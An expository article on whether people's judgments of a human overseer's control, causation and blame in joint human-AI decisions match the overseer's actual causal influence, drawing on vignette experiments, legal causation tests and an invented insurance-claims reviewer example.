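# Do lay judgments of human control over AI match the human's real causal influence?

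## What control, cause and blame mean here

When a person and an AI system produce an outcome together, other people judge the person's part in it. If a doctor signs a diagnosis that software proposed and the patient is injured, for example, they judge whether she was in control of the diagnosis, whether she caused the injury, and how much blame she deserves. Psychologists study such lay judgments mostly through vignette experiments, in which participants read short stories that differ in one detail and rate the characters. Engineers who study people working with machines instead measure the person's causal influence, which is how much the outcome, or its probability, would have differed had the person acted differently. Lay judgments may not match this influence, because observers usually know how badly things turned out and which rules the person broke, and either fact could affect their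 view of what the person could have done.

The answer matters because lawmakers and armed forces rely on humans as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and US defence policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment". In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) analysed such weapon systems by measuring the share of a person's choices that the system's output does not determine. They found that the human's contribution to the outcome is often small even when the human performs major functions. An observer who assumes that the person at the controls has control may therefore blame someone who could do almost nothing. Observers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and excuse someone who could easily have stopped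 the harm.

### An invented reviewer

In an invented example, an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims and makes 20 errors that harm the claimant. A reviewer must approve every decision before it takes effect, and the insurer gives her ten seconds per case. In that time she could spot two of the errors, for instance because a date on the first page is plainly wrong. Finding the other 18 requires reading the whole file. She can stop a decision only by naming the fault in it. She approves all 1,000 decisions.

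She formally approved all 20 harmful decisions, but 18 of them would still have gone out even if she had used her ten seconds as well as anyone could.

The time limit is generous compared with some real reviews. ProPublica reported from internal records that doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The catch rate of one in ten is lower than researchers have measured. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without a single edit, according to the medical reference service epocrates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026)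 reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, which would be five to seven of the reviewer's 20. They may have been able to catch more with more care, and that ability is what matters for control.

### Five questions

The word "responsible" has several meanings in ordinary speech. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story, retold in *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek*, about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the ship because of his office, responsible for its loss because of what he did, and also an irresponsible man. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call responsibility "a hopelessly equivocal concept" and leave it out of their theory of blame. They cite a study that found the term covers at least four things: causality, foreknowledge, intentionality and wrongfulness.

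For a human who works with an AI, five questions need separate answers.

**Control** is the person's ability, at the time, to notice a problem, act on it and so change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when, and command of her own actions, which someone whose attention inevitably drifts during a dull shift lacks. They also require intentions that fit the role, but these have more to do with whether she will use her control than with whether she has it. They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The reviewer's power to hold a case without naming a fault is also a pseudo-option.

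**Cause** concerns whether the outcome depended on what the person did or failed to do. **Intention** concerns whether she meant it. **Role responsibility** concerns what her position required of her. Douer and Meyer stress that an operator's assigned duties do not determine how much her actions affect the result. She may lack the authority to do her job, or she may have full authority to override the machine and still barely change the probabilities because of chance factors in the system or its surroundings.

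**Blame** draws on the other four. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that people who assign blame first detect that something violated a norm, a standard of what is usual, expected or required. They then ask whether an agent caused it, and whether the agent did so on purpose. If so, they weigh the agent's reasons. If not, they consider whether the agent should have prevented the event and had the capacity to do so. Capacity includes both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to avert it, so it comes close to control. Blame is directed at a person, unlike a judgment of wrongness, which is about an act.

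The five questions have different answers for the reviewer, and those answers also depend on whether she could spot the error.

| Question | The 2 errors she could spot | The other 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Control: could she notice, act and change the outcome? | Yes | No |
| Cause: did the outcome depend on her? | Yes | No |
| Intention: did she mean the harm? | No | No |
| Role responsibility: was checking her duty? | Yes | Yes |
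| Blame: does she deserve it? | Some, unless she has an excuse | Little or none, if observers weigh capacity |

The condition in the last cell matters because Malle and colleagues allow that people skip steps or reason towards a conclusion they already favour. Rival theories put blame first. In the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, for example, the urge to blame comes early and makes observers overestimate how much control the person had.

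An experimenter who asks only one of the five questions can easily report the result as an answer to another. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each. Participants rated separate statements about the same human or AI agent, including that protecting the defendant's rights was the agent's task, that the agent's decision led to the result, and that the agent should be blamed. They assigned tasks and authority more to humans than to AI systems, but rated the two about equally on cause and blame, so asking only about blame would have missed the difference in duties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, separates moral blame from financial responsibility. It cites earlier work in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that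 machines caused but expected developers to pay more.

### The but-for test and its limit

Under the but-for test, the standard legal test of cause, an act is a cause in fact if the harm would not have happened without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* defines it. Justice Antonin Scalia gave a baseball example in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but if the team wins 5–2, it did not. Many things can pass the test at once, since the 1–0 win also depended on good pitching and on the coach's choice of batter. Likewise, the reviewer's two missed errors depended on her, on the AI's developers and on the manager who set the time limit, and the test does not rank these causes.

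The case concerned a man who died with heroin and several other drugs in his body. The medical experts could not say whether he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The Court ruled that contributing to the death was not enough to make the heroin a cause of it.

The test fails when two contributors are each enough to produce the outcome. Scalia's opinion takes an example from a criminal law treatise in which one attacker stabs a man fatally while another, acting independently, shoots him in the head. The victim would have died from either wound alone, so under the test neither attacker caused his death. Courts generally convict anyway. The same problem arises if an AI and a reviewer can each turn down a claim and both wrongly turn down the same one. The claimant would still have gotten nothing if only one of them had refused.

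Douer and Meyer describe a graded measure that psychologists use for such cases. A person's causal responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would make the person's act decisive. When the outcome already depends on that person, N is 0 and the score is 1. In the double refusal, one change is needed, the AI approving the claim, so the reviewer scores 1/2. For her 18 undetectable errors, the but-for result of no influence is correct, because the AI's mistake is sufficient and her signature adds nothing.

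The law also treats failures to act differently from acts, which matters for anyone whose job is to catch a machine's mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two people act and either act alone would have been enough to cause a harm, both are liable. But courts mostly hold neither person liable when both failed to prevent a harm and either failure alone would have been enough for it to happen.

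For a stream of decisions, a difference in probability is more useful than a yes or no. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, score an action a against an alternative a′ by how much it raises the chance of harm:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)}

The chance of harm per case is 0.020 if the reviewer approves everything and 0.018 if she makes the best use of her ten seconds. The score is the difference, 0.002, or two fewer harms per thousand cases.

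The result depends on what the system is compared with. Schölkopf and Jin compare a system in which humans and AI share the work with one in which humans decide everything, and they call a harm inevitable if the human-only system would also have produced it. By that standard, most of the reviewer's 18 errors might be avoidable, since a person with the whole file and an hour to read it could have caught them. The two comparisons are consistent because the insurer could influence the harm even though the reviewer could not. However, Schölkopf and Jin do not always assign responsibility according to influence. When the AI refers a case to a human and the harm was inevitable, they assign responsibility to the human who decided the case.

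### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents usually describe the human's position relative to a "loop" of automated decisions. This vocabulary is common in military debate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition under which an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force "only with a human command". The same distinctions apply in a hospital, where *In the loop, out of sync* sets its experiments on an AI that sorts incoming patients by urgency.

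- **In the loop:** the human must approve each decision. The AI proposes that a patient is low priority, and nothing happens until a nurse confirms it.
- **On the loop:** the human may step in. The AI places patients in the queue by itself while the nurse watches the list and can move someone up.
- **Out of the loop:** the human has no part once the system runs. The AI orders the queue and nobody on the ward checks it, although the hospital board still chose to install it.

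These terms describe a person's formal position, not how much control they have. The insurance reviewer is in the loop for all 1,000 cases but has control over only two of the 20 errors. A nurse who is only on the loop, but has a short list and time to look at each patient, could have far more. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and criticises UK and EU law for focusing on certain arrangements, which risks making the human a scapegoat. Usage also varies. Schölkopf and Jin call a system human-in-the-loop when the AI passes only its uncertain cases to a person, who is out of the loop for the rest.

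### How to tell whether a judgment tracks influence

A judgment tracks the human's causal influence if it changes when that influence changes and stays the same when only the outcome or the norm changes.

In one design, the experimenter holds influence fixed and varies the outcome or the norm. Some participants might read that the reviewer had ten seconds and approved a faulty decision, and that the claimant then went without treatment. Others would read the same story, except that a clerk happened to correct the mistake the next morning. The reviewer had the same control when she approved the decision, so participants should rate it the same in both versions. To vary the norm, the experimenter could have her skip a sign-in form that has no bearing on the errors. Norms can be statistical (what people usually do) or prescriptive (what they ought to do). A reviewer who signs in on an old form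 that nobody uses but the rules still allow breaks only the statistical norm.

The other comparison varies influence and keeps the outcome and the norm fixed. In both versions the reviewer approves the same 20 errors and breaks no rule, but some participants read that she had ten seconds per case and could have caught two errors, while others read that she had ten minutes and could have caught 16. The second group should rate her control higher. An experimenter needs both comparisons, because participants could pass the fixed-influence comparison by giving every reviewer the same rating, and this one by reacting to any change in the story.

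These factors are hard to separate in real stories. A reader who learns that a patient died may infer that the warning signs were visible, and so credit the reviewer with more control than she had in the story. Stating explicitly what she could have seen helps to rule this out. Giving her more time also creates an expectation that she will use it, so changing her influence can also change the norm. Blame should respond to norms because it depends partly on duty. A rise in blame after she breaks a rule is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge influence, while a rise in control ratings when her abilities are unchanged is much stronger evidence.

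Ratings of cause partly reflect how much control a person had. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which participants rated people who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause than people who did the same thing without it. Knowledge led participants to imagine more ways the person could have prevented the outcome. By the but-for test, both kinds of people had the same effect on the outcome, but the knowledgeable ones had more control because they could notice the problem.

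## Experiments on side effects and bad outcomes

The best-known experiment that keeps a person's influence fixed and changes only the outcome is about a company chairman and doesn't involve AI. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each person one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", adds that he only wants to make as much profit as he can, and says to start the program. They do, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the program helps the environment and the chairman does not care about helping it.

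Among readers of the first story, 82% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while 23% of readers of the second said he intentionally helped it. This gap is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. People call a foreseen but unwanted side effect intentional more often when it is bad than when it is good. Knobe found a similar gap with a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and whose order moves a squad either into or out of the enemy's line of fire. Participants also rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved. Across both pairs of stories, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4.

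The chairman has the same control and causal influence in both stories, because in each he knows what the program will do to the environment and could prevent the effect by refusing to start it. But Knobe asked about intention, blame and praise, not control or cause. His result shows that changing the outcome can change some judgments of a person whose influence stays the same, but judgments of control might or might not change in the same way.

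### How well the result holds up

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, using a seven-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question. The two groups' ratings of intention differed by 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment. The gap between blame and praise was larger, at 2.42. These are very large effects for psychology, and about 95% of the separate samples showed the gap in intention.

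Both studies used convenience samples of volunteers. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the two stories to a random sample of the German population and found a wider gap than almost any earlier study had. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers than among other people, although managers gave the chairman no more blame. Blame did not depend wholly on perceived intention, since readers who denied that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally still gave him 3.7 out of 6 for blame. Readers who denied that he had helped it intentionally gave him 2.3 for praise.

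Outside the chairman story, the effect is less reliable. For *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote 16 stories, half harmful and half helpful, gave each to 26 Iranian students, and did not find the effect. Groups of 26 are large enough to show a gap as wide as Knobe's, so their size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choice of stories may matter more. For *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018) asked Chinese students which of nine misfortunes they would care about most and least, then gave them a story about each. The usual gap appeared for the topic they cared about most, often their own job prospects, but not for the one they cared about least, often relations between two companies.

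| Study | Participants | Harm called intentional | Help called intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 people in a park | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 people in a park | 77% | 30% |
| Klein and colleagues | 7,982 people | 5.3 out of 7 | 2.2 out of 7 |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues | 2,295 people in Germany | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, topic they cared about most | Chinese students | 55% | 8% |
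| Liao and colleagues, topic they cared about least | Chinese students | 22% | 24% |

Most readers presumably care about an injured patient or a family without insurance money, so stories about people who oversee AI systems probably belong with the stories that produce the gap.

### Whether anger explains the gap

If readers call the harm intentional because the chairman makes them angry, anger is distorting their judgment. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, tested this in three studies. In the first, people who described themselves as quick to anger were slightly less inclined to call the harm intentional, the opposite of what the anger explanation predicts. In the second, 238 people wrote about either a time they felt extremely angry or their last trip to the grocery store, then judged both chairman stories. The gap between their ratings of the two stories was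 equally wide in both groups. Ratings of the harm story were already at the top of the scale, so the third study used agents with better motives, such as a city planner who fights pollution knowing his plan will cost jobs. Neither anger nor amusement changed the ratings.

The anger in these studies was mild. At the end of the second, the median participant in the angry group rated their anger 1 on a scale from 0 to 8. Earlier research supports the same conclusion, though, since patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion show the usual gap, and so do psychopaths. Both groups still feel anger, which is why Díaz and colleagues tested anger separately. They did not rule out an unemotional wish to blame as an explanation. In all three studies, people who held the agent more responsible also judged the side effect more intentional.

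### Whether the gap is a reasonable inference

Some researchers think readers are making no mistake, because an act that breaks a norm is better evidence of what is in a person's mind than an act that complies with one. In the harm story, the vice-president gives the chairman a reason to stop, and he goes ahead anyway, which reveals something about him. In the help story he has no such reason, so going ahead reveals very little. Díaz and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both discuss this view.

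The chairman also announces his indifference, and readers may hold that against him in both stories. Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023), in *Moral Bookkeeping*, propose that people judge the outcome and the attitude separately and then add the two verdicts:

total responsibility = responsibility for the outcome + responsibility for the attitude

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader scores harm to the environment at −3, help at +3, and indifference at −2. The chairman then gets −5 in the harm story and +1 in the help story, so he receives far more blame than praise even though this reader weighs good and bad outcomes equally. A preliminary test partly supported the proposal, but people condemned the indifference alone more harshly than the indifference and the harmful decision together, which a simple sum of two faults cannot explain. Douven and colleagues worried that the answer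 to one question was affecting the next, so they redesigned the experiment to have each participant answer each question about a different story.

Liao and colleagues' results do not settle the matter. If readers were reacting only to the agent's stated indifference, their own interest in the topic should make no difference. But a reader who does not care about relations between two companies may see no norm there to break, in which case the agent's indifference reveals nothing.

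The argument is a good defence of the readers' judgments of intention and blame, because both concern the chairman's state of mind. It would not justify a difference in ratings of control, because a chairman who cares about the environment and one who does not can both stop the program with one word. Likewise, if the insurance reviewer did not care about claimants, she might deserve more blame for the two errors she could have spotted, but she would be no more able to spot the other 18.

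### When one person decides and another carries it out

In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues rewrote the chairman story so that the chairman deliberates and decides on the program while the vice-president plans and implements it. Participants rated each person's blame or praise and how much he intended the effect, both from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into one score per person.

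In the first version, with 56 participants, the chairman scored 78 when the program harmed the environment and 44 when it helped, while the vice-president scored 77 and 75. The familiar asymmetry therefore appeared for the decider but not for the implementer. In a larger, preregistered repeat with 164 people, in which the program was clearly the chairman's idea, the chairman scored 73 and 29, and the vice-president 64 and 54. The vice-president's scores now differed too, but by much less (0.33 standard deviations, against 1.65 for the chairman). When participants instead chose what share of a month's income each man should pay as a fine or receive as a reward, the gap for the vice-president was too small to distinguish from chance.

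Gantman and colleagues conclude that people see implementers less as moral agents. But in the first version, the vice-president scored as high as the chairman for the harm. His scores showed no asymmetry because he also received plenty of credit for the good outcome. This fits an earlier study they describe, in which people blamed the chief executive when a risky investment failed but also praised advisers and staff when it succeeded. The score also combines blame with intention, so it can't show which of these differed between the two men.

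In a separate experiment, 144 people read about an oil spill modelled on the Deepwater Horizon disaster and rated how much three companies were to blame, from 0 to 100. The company that made the decisions averaged 79, the one that installed the faulty rig 61, and the one that owned the rig 46. When participants had to divide 100% of the blame, they gave the three companies 44%, 32% and 22%. A US judge had divided blame for the real spill 67%, 30% and 3%. Gantman and colleagues caution that some participants may have known of the ruling, and that the judge had different information.

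Whether these judgments track influence depends on what would have happened if the implementer had refused. If the chairman could have replaced him within the hour, a refusal would have changed almost nothing. Gantman and colleagues suggest that people may well see implementers as replaceable, but they did not vary replaceability. They cite research by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) on team games, where blame did follow influence, as people blamed players more for a defeat when their performance was more decisive. The influence of a reviewer who signs off an AI's proposals is hard to judge, because she may do little more in practice than carry out the AI's choice, even though the decision is formally hers.

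### The same act with a harmless or harmful result

The chairman knew what would happen, but a person who overlooks an AI's mistake usually does not, so accidents are a closer comparison. In a story that Alicke and Davis used in 1989, Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs, takes his gun, sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom and fires, killing a man. Some participants read that the man was a burglar, and others that he was an innocent family friend. Garmess could not have known which. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports that, on scales from 0 to 10, the first group gave him 3.6 for blame and 2.5 for punishment, and the second group 5.8 and 4.5. Philosophers use the term moral luck when something outside a person's control affects how others judge him.

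A bad outcome can greatly increase the punishment people choose. In another story, a driver steers through a pile of leaves. When the pile hid only sticks, 3% of participants gave her a jail sentence, but when it hid two children, 80% wanted her jailed for several months or more. The effect on other judgments is often modest. Nobes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of an outcome had an average correlation of 0.17 with blame and 0.08 with responsibility.

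Much of the effect on blame seems to come from how negligent readers think the person was. Stories about accidents rarely mention how careful the person was, so readers make their own assumptions. In an earlier study, Nobes and Martin found that readers judged an agent equally negligent whether they were told nothing about her care or told that she was careless. Readers also assume more carelessness when the result is worse. Nobes and colleagues gave the Garmess story to 300 people and varied both the victim and the weapon, a gun or a baseball bat. The victim's identity accounted for roughly 19% of the variation in how negligent Garmess seemed, and the weapon for only 4%. A second experiment, with 241 people, varied whether Garmess was armed and whether the visitor was harmed. A bad outcome raised punishment directly, but it raised blame mainly by making Garmess seem more negligent.

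Of the judgments in these experiments, negligence is the closest to control, because a reader who calls Garmess negligent assumes that he could have foreseen the danger and taken more care. If the same act looks more negligent after a death, observers are probably crediting the person with more foresight than they would have beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

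This inference is sometimes sound. Careless drivers hit more children than careful ones, so when a story leaves out how careful the driver was, an injured child is evidence that she was careless. The inference is harder to defend for Garmess, since the story describes what he heard, saw and did, and every detail up to the shot is the same in both versions. Readers may also blame Garmess first and then call him negligent to justify the blame, as Alicke's model proposes. Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings could fit that order too.

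Experiments conflict on whether clearly stating that a person took care protects them from outcome effects. Enzle and Hawkins (1992) found that the victim's identity affected blame when Garmess used a gun but not when he used a bat. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis (2004) found an effect with both weapons, and a slight one even when Garmess was unarmed and only called out. Nobes and colleagues found almost the reverse of the 1992 result, with the victim's identity affecting blame with the bat but not with the gun.

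### Judging both versions side by side

In most of these experiments, each participant reads only one version, so they can't see that the versions differ only in luck. Kneer and Machery (2019) had the same people judge a lucky and an unlucky agent together. A large majority then rated the two agents equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong, though judgments of punishment remained more sensitive to the outcome. It seems that most people, on reflection, don't believe luck should affect blame, even though it affects their ratings when they see only one case.

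Participants who see both versions might give equal ratings merely to look consistent. The chairman experiment offers a check, because people who judge both of its stories are under the same pressure, yet the gap remains. In Liao and colleagues' second experiment, 81 students judged both chairmen, and 36% said the harm was intentional while 9% said the help was. Díaz and colleagues' second study also gave every participant both stories, and the typical ratings stayed at opposite ends of the scale. The wish to look consistent is therefore not enough to make people give equal answers. Participants seem to think that the two chairmen really differ and that the lucky and unlucky agents do not.

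People who judge a real accident, such as managers or jurors, usually know only the outcome that happened, just as the participants who read only one version of the story did.

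## Experiments on broken norms and judged causes

Like bad outcomes, broken norms can change how people judge someone's part in an event. In many experiments, people rate an act that breaks a norm as more of a cause than a normal act that contributed just as much. Psychologists call this the normality effect, and it reverses in some situations. None of the experiments below involves AI. Participants judged cause in most of them, whether a person was forced in some, and control in only a few.

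### The speeding driver and the missing pens

In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) had 174 students read about John, who drives at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone and hits another car at an intersection, injuring its driver. Half the students read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Each student then named the primary cause of the accident. Of the 87 students who read about the present, 43 named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. On scales from 0 to 10, the cocaine raised ratings of John as a cause from 5.7 to 6.5 and ratings of his responsibility from 6.1 to 7.0. It did not reliably change how much compensation students awarded the injured driver.

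John's speed and the crash were the same in both versions, so his influence did not change, but the students' answers did. They may have assumed that a man with cocaine at home drives more recklessly, or drives on drugs. Alicke's second study leaves less room for such assumptions. Robert misses a concert after four delays, which students were told to assume were equally long. One delay was his own fault, such as a police stop for speeding, and the other three were bad luck. When asked how events could have gone differently, students named the blameworthy delay most often. But the speeding stop was also the delay Robert could most easily have avoided, so these answers may partly reflect his control.

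*An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) retells a better-known story from a 2008 paper by Knobe and Fraser. A university department keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and none are left when someone needs one. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, although it would not have arisen if either had left a pen. In a later version by Phillips and others, professors may take pens too, and people are less inclined to name the professor as the cause.

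Gill and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 people with five stories of this kind. In one, Sam and Brook take a library's only two copies of a new book. In some versions, Sam checks his copy out normally. In others, his late fees bar him from borrowing, so he slips it into his bag. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sam had caused the library to run out. When Brook had followed the rules, Sam's rating was 2.3 points higher if he had broken them than if he had followed them, a difference of more than a third of the scale's range.

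The cocaine in Alicke's study had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the rule against it has nothing to do with car crashes, whereas rules about pens and library books exist partly to keep those items available. If so, people would see the insurance reviewer as somewhat more of a cause of the errors after the reviewer skipped an irrelevant sign-in form, and as much more of a cause after the reviewer skipped a check meant to catch errors.

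### When one person's violation reduces another's part

When one person breaks a rule, it also affects how people judge the others involved. In *Carter v. Towne*, a case from 1870, a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court held that the women's negligence meant the seller had not caused the injury. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary people reason the same way.

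In one experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends at an antique store, and Bill either buys the right half from a friend or steals it. When Bill stole it, people agreed more that he had caused the two to own the pair, and agreed less that Sue had, than when he bought it. In a second experiment, Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, and this deletes some emails. Suzy's rating as a cause fell by about half when company rules barred Billy from logging on then. It still fell, from 4.3 to 2.9, when the result was good because the deleted emails contained viruses. A wish to excuse Suzy can't explain that drop, since nobody needs an excuse for a good result.

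The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 7, of the person or event that stayed the same in each of the four experiments.

| Story | Other cause normal | Other cause forbidden or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Bookends, both halves needed | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Computer, both log-ons needed | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Motion detector, both people needed | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Motion detector, either person enough | 4.6 | 4.5 |
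| Coin and dice, both needed | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Coin and dice, either enough | 4.3 | 4.5 |

In the motion detector story, Suzy is supposed to arrive at 9 am, and in one version Billy has been told not to. Both arrive at 9 and the detector goes off. If it takes two people to set it off, participants rate Suzy as less of a cause when Billy disobeys. If one person is enough, his disobedience doesn't change her rating.

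Gill and colleagues' results rule out the simple account that people share out a fixed amount of causation, so that whatever Billy gains Suzy must lose. In their stories, breaking a rule raised a person's causal rating more when the other person had broken one too (2.75 points, against 2.3 when the other had not). If the total were fixed, the other person's rating would also have fallen more in that case. Instead it fell less, by 0.43 points when the other person had broken a rule and by 0.88 when they had not.

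If the developers of the insurance AI had skipped a required test, observers would probably see the reviewer as less of a cause of the two errors she could have caught, even though the skipped test would not have changed how easily she could catch them.

### When either cause would have been enough

An unusual act can seem more or less of a cause than a usual one, depending on how the causes combine. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Icard and others in which Professor Smith applies for new computers to two committees, one of them the budget committee, and both approve. If she needs both approvals, people see the budget committee as more of a cause when it almost never approves anything than when it almost always does. If one approval is enough, a committee that rarely approves seems less of a cause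 than one that usually does.

Morris and colleagues measured these effects in finer steps with a game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one experiment, he wins a dollar only if the first ball is green and the second is blue. The chance of drawing each colour varied from 10% to 100%, and 999 people rated how much drawing the green ball caused him to win. The green ball's rating rose when green was rare and fell when blue was rare. The fall matches the superseding that Kominsky and colleagues found. In a second experiment, either colour was enough to win, and both effects reversed, so the green ball's rating fell when green was rare and rose when blue was rare.

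A person who tracks influence should make some of these shifts. One way to measure an event's influence in such a game is to subtract the chance of winning without it from the chance of winning with it. In Kominsky and colleagues' coin-and-dice story, when Alex needs heads and a roll of two dice above 2, the roll succeeds 35 times in 36, so heads raises his chance of winning from 0 to 97%. When he needs a roll above 11, heads raises it only from 0 to 3%, so people were right to rate the coin lower in that game.

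If either heads or a high roll is enough to win, the pattern reverses, and heads adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of winning when the dice almost always succeed but 97 when they almost never do. The ratings in Kominsky and colleagues' experiment hardly differed (4.3 and 4.5), so people there missed a large change in influence. Morris and colleagues' participants gave more credit when the other cause was rare, as this measure implies they should.

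However, by this measure, an event's own rarity is no reason to give it more or less credit. If half the balls in the second box are blue and Joe needs both colours, drawing green raises his chance of winning from 0 to 50%, whether green balls are one in ten or nine in ten. So the extra credit for a rare green ball does not match its influence, and neither does the reduced credit when either colour is enough.

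### Unusual acts and forbidden acts

The coin and the balls involve statistical norms, while theft and disobedience break prescriptive ones. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* lists intended functions as another kind, since a machine part can fail to work as designed. Gill and colleagues tested these norms of proper functioning on 3,000 people. In one story, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch a battery. People rated the red wire as more of a cause, by 1.0 to 1.6 points out of 7, if it was not supposed to touch the battery. They rated it as less of a cause if the black wire was the one not supposed to touch it. Since people don't blame wires, a wish to blame cannot fully explain the normality effect.

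Statistical and prescriptive norms are hard to separate in everyday stories because people mostly obey rules, so forbidden acts are also unusual. A reader who learns that Billy has orders to stay away may expect him to obey. Suzy's arrival at 9 then seems unlikely to set off a detector that needs two people, and her lower rating is partly reasonable. Roxborough and Cumby separated the two norms in the pens story by having professors regularly take pens despite the ban. According to Gill and colleagues, people still tended to see the professor as the cause. The ban therefore matters even when breaking it is common, as it might be in an office where everyone approves the AI's proposals without reading the file.

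Gill and colleagues also cite evidence that the normality effect appears in children as young as five and applies to omissions as well as acts, so it could affect judgments of an overseer who fails to step in.

All these experiments tested judgments of one cause at a time, but an explanation can also name several together. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) give the example of someone blaming a stomachache on both the chocolate cake and the blueberry pie they ate. In two experiments, they found that judgments of such pairs, like judgments of single causes, depend on how likely the events were, and that people do not form them simply by combining their judgments of each event. Existing models of causal judgment, once extended to pairs, predicted most of the results but failed to predict some patterns, particularly when people explained negative outcomes.

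Asking people only about the reviewer may therefore miss the explanation they find best. They might attribute a wrongly refused claim to the combination of her approval and the ten-second limit, which neither she nor her manager fully caused.

### Forced or free

Freedom to act is closer to control than causation is, because a person with no other option could not have changed the outcome. Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, describe a 2009 experiment by Phillips and Knobe in which a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug against the doctor's will. People said the doctor was forced to prescribe the drug when it would save the patient, but said he was not forced when it would kill the patient, although the chief's order was just as binding.

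Young and Phillips then asked instead whether the chief forced the doctor. People now said that the chief used more force when the drug killed than when it saved. In the fatal version, they agreed more strongly that the chief forced the doctor than that the doctor was forced, although the two statements describe the same event. The same difference appeared in a case where a commander orders soldiers to torture captured rebels. Agreement averaged 5.5 for "the commander forced the soldiers" and 4.5 for the statement that they were forced by him.

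A story's point of view can also change how much people think one character forced another to act. In another experiment by Young and Phillips, a captain in a storm orders a sailor to throw the passengers overboard to save the ship. Participants rated how much the captain forced the sailor on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.1 when the story followed the captain and 4.0 when it followed the sailor, though the order and the act were the same. They conclude that people adjust their judgments of force to suit whichever person they are blaming.

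They also found that people rated the storm 5.4 for forcing the crew to throw cargo overboard but only 2.8 for forcing them to throw passengers overboard, even though the ship was equally close to sinking. This difference may be partly reasonable, because in ordinary speech "forced" can mean that a person had no acceptable alternative. Drowning passengers is much worse than losing cargo, so the sailor had a far stronger reason to refuse. On this reading, a rating of force includes a view about what she ought to have done, which makes it a poor measure of what she was able to do.

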